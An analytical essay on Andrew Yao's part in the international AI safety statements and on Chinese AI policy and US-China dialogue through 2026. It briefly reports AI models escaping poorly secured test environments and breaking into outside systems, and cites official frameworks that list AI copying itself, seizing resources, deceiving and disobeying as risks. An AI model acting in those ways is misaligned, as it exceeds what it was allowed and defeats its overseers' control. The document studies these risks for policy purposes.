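The signatories' demands on cyberattacks were the most practical of the series. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that the defenders can repair flaws before a wider release, and to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities. They also asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model needs testing and perhaps a delay before release. They wanted a "legal compact" to enforce this, rather than relying on voluntary promises alone.

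On biology, they asked developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous knowledge from the training data. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening works whichever model a would-be attacker used, as long as the attacker has to order the material.

As the London signatories described it, AI had come close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks or had crossed it, though they did not say this or use the phrase "red line" in their statement. They asked for controls on dangerous abilities that the Beijing signatories had wanted no system to have.

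The statement also forecasts that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities. That period ends in April 2027, and the evidence by late 2026 is indirect. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes cases, such as the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which models got out of poorly secured test environments and broke into outside systems. These cases support the claim that AI can carry out serious attacks, but they happened during testing, so they do not show that a small criminal gang can now do the same. An AI-assisted attack by such a gang on a hospital network or power grid would be much better evidence.

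Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk from AI. He may be right, but this does little to weaken the London forecast, which is about misuse and does not depend on existential risk. A bigger problem is that the signatories did not list the state-level capabilities they had in mind, so the forecast will be hard to score.

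### Other open letters

Yao's signature on these five statements does not show that he supports every open letter on AI risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, asked for an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, much as he and others had in Shanghai two months before. Similar content is not evidence that he signed it, or that he signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk or the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Reuters' report on the October 2026 letter by about 400 scientists names Hinton and Bengio as signatories but does not mention Yao, so it does not establish whether he signed.

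### How the demands changed

The demands became more specific in some respects and less specific in others. The table compares four of them across the statements of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

| Demand | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Models above a capability threshold | Models and training runs above a threshold | Registration and disclosure, with an international body to promote them | None |
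| Evidence of safety | Developers satisfy regulators that systems will not cross red lines | Tests, quantitative guarantees or proofs | Audited safety cases | Testing before release above cyber thresholds |
| Response to danger | Immediate shutdown of all copies | Limits on distribution and operation | Tripwires and emergency plans | Delayed release and restricted access |
| Money for safety | One third of AI research budgets | At least one third | A "significant fraction" of world spending | "Sustained investment", with no figure |

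The signatories' early demands were ambitious and sometimes included figures, but did not specify who would carry them out. By London, the signatories were asking for steps that a company or ministry could begin within months. They also addressed a narrower set of dangers, and mentioned loss of control only as one of the risks ahead.

### What governments and developers have taken up

Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to putting the red lines into practice. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. A companion report tested 18 models against them. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, so the dialogues probably had some influence. But the Venice signatories were building on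 policies some developers had already adopted, and the laboratory could have taken the idea from those policies.

By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had also signed commitments that include safety teams and safety testing, though Concordia AI found the companies' descriptions of what they were doing rather generic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* said that none of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them.

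Governments have taken up testing before release, but mostly without making it compulsory. The UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023), issued two weeks after the Oxford meeting, records plans to invest in public testing of frontier models, "depending on their circumstances". Until October 2026, however, the American government was blocking US laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters. A month earlier, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord on safety measures. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, so it falls short of the legal compact that the London signatories wanted.

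Chinese leaders now use language close to that of the Venice and London statements. In a July 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* adds misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and crisis mechanisms "on a global scale". The similar wording does not prove that the Venice and London statements influenced Chinese leaders, and it may not carry the same meaning. A contributor to a discussion of the speech in Stanford's DigiChina *Forum* called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

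The London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that the two countries began a dialogue on AI in September 2026. An international body with real powers seems far off. In October, the 400 scientists were still asking for one that would oversee containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, two years after Yao and others made a similar request in Venice.

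The demand for a third of research budgets seems to have had the least effect. Zhou Bowen gave his estimate of 1% nine months after the Oxford signatories first made the demand.

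## How observers in China and abroad explain and judge Yao's role

Yao has explained why he warns about AI, but observers can still disagree about his motives, whether Chinese leaders listen to him, and how much foreigners can learn from him about China's intentions. Most analysts write about Chinese experts as a group and give him a paragraph or two, so much of the evidence about him is indirect.

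### Why he speaks

The simplest explanation for Yao's warnings is that he believes them. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024), of the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to around 2020 and says they became more frequent and urgent in 2023. He doesn't quote the early talks, so the June 2023 dialogue with Russell remains the earliest warning with a firm date. But if Sheehan is right, Yao raised the subject before ChatGPT made it popular and before any government held a summit on it. Singer and colleagues, who also wrote for Carnegie and conducted dozens of interviews, thought that the experts around Yao "appear genuinely concerned", which is probably as much as an outsider can establish about their sincerity or his.

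Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay about three of Yao's peers, offers a less flattering explanation. It suggests that some Chinese experts may comment on AI safety largely to join a supposed global class of farsighted technical visionaries. This is more likely the more recent and less substantive their engagement is. Yao's engagement is not especially recent, but it looks less substantive because his own talks contain few proposals. Status seems a weak motive for someone who won the Turing Award more than twenty years before he began to sign joint statements, although the dialogues gave him a new role as a kind of scientific diplomat.

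Yao is also useful to the Chinese state. Sheehan notes that officials have repeatedly worried that other countries might shut China out of international governance, and a Turing laureate who spent decades at American universities is a good person to send to the meetings. This explains why officials would tolerate his warnings and give him a platform, but not why he started making them. Xi Jinping launched his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about three years after the talks that Sheehan mentions and four months after the dialogue with Russell. Yao could be sincere even if the state supports him for its own reasons.

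It is generally difficult to judge what Chinese experts believe because they do not speak with complete freedom. Logogram points out that they tend not to voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that officials sometimes instruct a prominent person to promote a message. But where the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable leeway, and what they choose to talk about partly indicates what they think.

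This makes Yao's silences harder to interpret than his statements. In his reported talks he has not asked anyone to stop developing AI, which could reflect either his opinion or his caution. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zeng Yi, who sits on a national committee on AI governance, both signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Neither seems to have lost his position over it. Yao could probably have asked for a pause in 2023 too, so he more likely did not want one.

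Some foreigners suspect that Chinese scientists' warnings about AI are staged for foreign audiences. Logogram answers that most of the statements it collected are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and were often made to exclusively Chinese audiences, so they would be a poor way to mislead foreigners. This argument is strong for Huang and the other two scientists in the essay, whom Logogram chose partly because Western media had covered them less. It is weaker for Yao, whose best-known warnings are joint texts with Western scientists. Still, he told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated", and AI Frontiers describes that conference as almost exclusively domestic until the following year.

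### The charge of inconsistency

Yao trains people who build advanced AI, publishes research on making language models reason better, and tells young scientists to embrace the technology. This looks odd if he thinks AI could eliminate humanity.

In his defense, Yao could argue that safety research needs people who understand frontier systems, and that someone has to teach them. He might also believe that other countries will build AGI whatever Tsinghua does. He has not made that argument in his reported talks, and it is dangerous because every developer in a race can use it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is open to the same charge because he was running one of the leading AI companies when, in September 2026, he called on the industry to slow itself down.

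None of this shows that Yao is insincere, since many people think a technology can be both valuable and dangerous. But it raises the question of how he divides his effort. In Oxford, he and his co-signatories asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They didn't ask universities to do the same with their staff, but if Yao applied that share to the fifty professors he wants for his College of AI, about seventeen would work on safety. The number who actually do would be better evidence of his priorities than more speeches.

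### Xi's letter and the party's 2024 decision

In June 2024, twenty years after Yao moved to Tsinghua, Xi Jinping wrote him a public letter. Singer and colleagues describe it as praise for his scientific work and report no praise for his warnings. Yao had by then signed the Oxford and Beijing statements and co-authored the *Science* paper, so the letter suggests that he had kept the leadership's favour despite his warnings, but it is not evidence that the leadership endorsed them.

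The following month, Communist Party leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In its decision, they called for China to establish what Sheehan translates as "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It was hard to tell what they meant, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The phrase can refer to a model that escapes human control, a hacked server or politically sensitive text.

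Sheehan inferred from the clause's placement that the party's drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. They put it in a subsection on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and dealt with online content elsewhere. But the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not explicitly mention the extreme risks Yao talks about. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, came closer, calling for research on "frontier safety technology". According to Singer and colleagues, its author was a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so it is weaker evidence of what the national leadership thought.

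In July, only weeks before the decision, Yao and Zhou Bowen argued in Shanghai for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. Party drafters work on a text like this for months, so a speech that late is very unlikely to have produced the clause. Yao may have given private advice earlier, but there is no public record of it.

Some of his colleagues' links to policy are easier to trace. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, chaired the science ministry's expert committee that in 2021 asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's 2023 initiative contains almost the same words. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, argued in a co-written 2021 paper that AGI would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. As of August 2024, he was also the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making circle.

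The case for Yao's influence rests mostly on his standing. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and says that his word carries significant weight in policy circles. Such standing matters more in China than it would in the United States, because academics fill Chinese government advisory bodies while company executives tend to dominate the American debate. Yao probably helped make extreme risk a respectable subject among officials. Neither Carnegie study reports evidence that he changed a particular policy, such as an official crediting him or a party document using one of his phrases.

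### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao's clearest institutional role in this field is in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its leaders describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Yao gave a keynote, and his Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was one of the event's two hosts.

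Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese institute to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments about the possibility by the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. Over the next few months rumours spread, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions, apparently hoping theirs would become the official one. CnAISDA avoided a choice between them by being a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua.

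CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and, to a lesser extent, to advise the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it did not test frontier models itself, though some of its members did, and it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. The British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said that the network had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning body, later confirmed this, but the exact relationship remained unclear.

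A nonbinding document presented at the launch called for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yao had signed a call for such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. This is the best available example of ideas from the dialogues reaching a body with state backing, although Xue also took part in the dialogues and could just as easily have brought the ideas there.

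Singer and colleagues thought that the government backed CnAISDA primarily to take part in global discussions, and they treated the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of its influence at home. Their assessment afterwards in AI Frontiers was mixed. CnAISDA had hosted well-attended panels on topics such as technical verification, and companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. But DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second. They called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", although the party had seemed to promise something closer to supervision in 2024.

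### How people in China see him

Chinese coverage of Yao falls into two kinds that rarely overlap. Profiles and Tsinghua's official pages present him as a great scientist who came home and trained a generation of talent for the country. Reports of his warnings are mostly conference news, in which he is one speaker among several. A *China Newsweek* headline in July 2026 did mention his "warning", but that warning was about scientists' careers. These are only examples, but like Xi's letter, they suggest that official praise goes mostly to Yao's work as a teacher.

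Many influential people in China also have other priorities. Sheehan reports that scholars and advisers often repeat a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Fu describes a group of accelerationist advisers who see AI as a new "engine" of growth that will lift every other industry. Their position is easy to understand if one considers economic stagnation or dependence on American technology a more certain danger than rogue AI. But it doesn't really address Yao's concern that development itself could produce the danger.

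Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between growth and control has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how Chinese leaders see the economy and their technological position. The first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, was restrictive, but the government wanted growth after the pandemic lockdowns, and the final version gave development and safety equal emphasis. If this pattern holds, leaders' response to Yao's warnings may depend as much on their confidence in China's position as on the quality of his argument.

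Not all scientists who take AI risk seriously share Yao's focus. On the same stage in 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and a colleague of Yao's at Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, yet had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He worried about deepfakes and biased algorithms, and then dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. Zhang's view is a useful reminder that serious harm may not require superhuman systems, but one could accept it and still worry about such systems.

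Huang prefers stronger defences to slower progress, and has said that one should build better shields instead of blunting the spear. But Logogram notes that Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research, whereas Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai has. A Chinese scientist's concern about safety, including Yao's, is more informative when the institution he leads spends money on safety.

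### How foreigners use his words

In August 2024 *The Economist* portrayed a Chinese elite split between accelerationists, who wanted faster development, and prominent scientists who opposed them, including Yao. This account is useful to readers who assume that everyone in China thinks alike, but it makes Yao look more opposed to rapid development than he is, since he spends much of his time training people to advance AI. In a less dramatic and probably more accurate account that month, Sheehan described concern that began among elite scientists and then gained some traction with policymakers, who remained at least as worried about falling behind the United States.

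In 2026, MIRI quoted Yao alongside Xi, other Chinese leaders, official documents and fellow scholars in a memo meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. Yao's words show that a leading figure in a government-backed body takes existential risk seriously. They don't show that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers, because he does not speak for the government and has not asked for a halt. The memo is also a collection of "promising signals", and MIRI's October 2026 update did not include the Chinese government's hostile response to an American slowdown proposal the month before.

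That response matters because of an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears: America should slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He complains that people who argue this often begin by admitting that they aren't experts on China. Yao's warnings are good evidence that some people in China worry about losing control of AI, but they do little to show that China would slow down. Sheehan, who takes Chinese concern seriously, still called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot".

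### What Beijing was doing by late 2026

By late 2026, official documents were better evidence of the government's thinking than anything Yao had said. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots, and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The September 2026 framework, as quoted by MIRI, warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models.

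In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence far beyond it. If so, they expect rapid progress, as Yao does, but don't share his fear of where it leads.

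When Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown in September, China's commerce ministry attacked it as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips, which made it easy to see the plan as an attempt to keep China behind. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) went further and argued that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The state-run *Global Times* published that article, so it reflects the official line more than expert opinion at large. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei also thought Chinese developers should keep advancing.

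The reaction was milder outside official statements. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were sceptical of the idea but did not reject it. This is the audience Yao is best placed to persuade, and it seems open to argument.

China and the United States also held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither report mentions Yao. On 19 November, Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US treasury secretary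 Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead there. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

These agreements are modest, and none requires either country to slow down. But an incident channel is close to something Yao and his co-signatories had asked for in Venice, and rivals can use one without trusting each other much. If China used the channel to report a serious failure in one of its own models, that would be much stronger evidence of its intentions than any scientist's warning.
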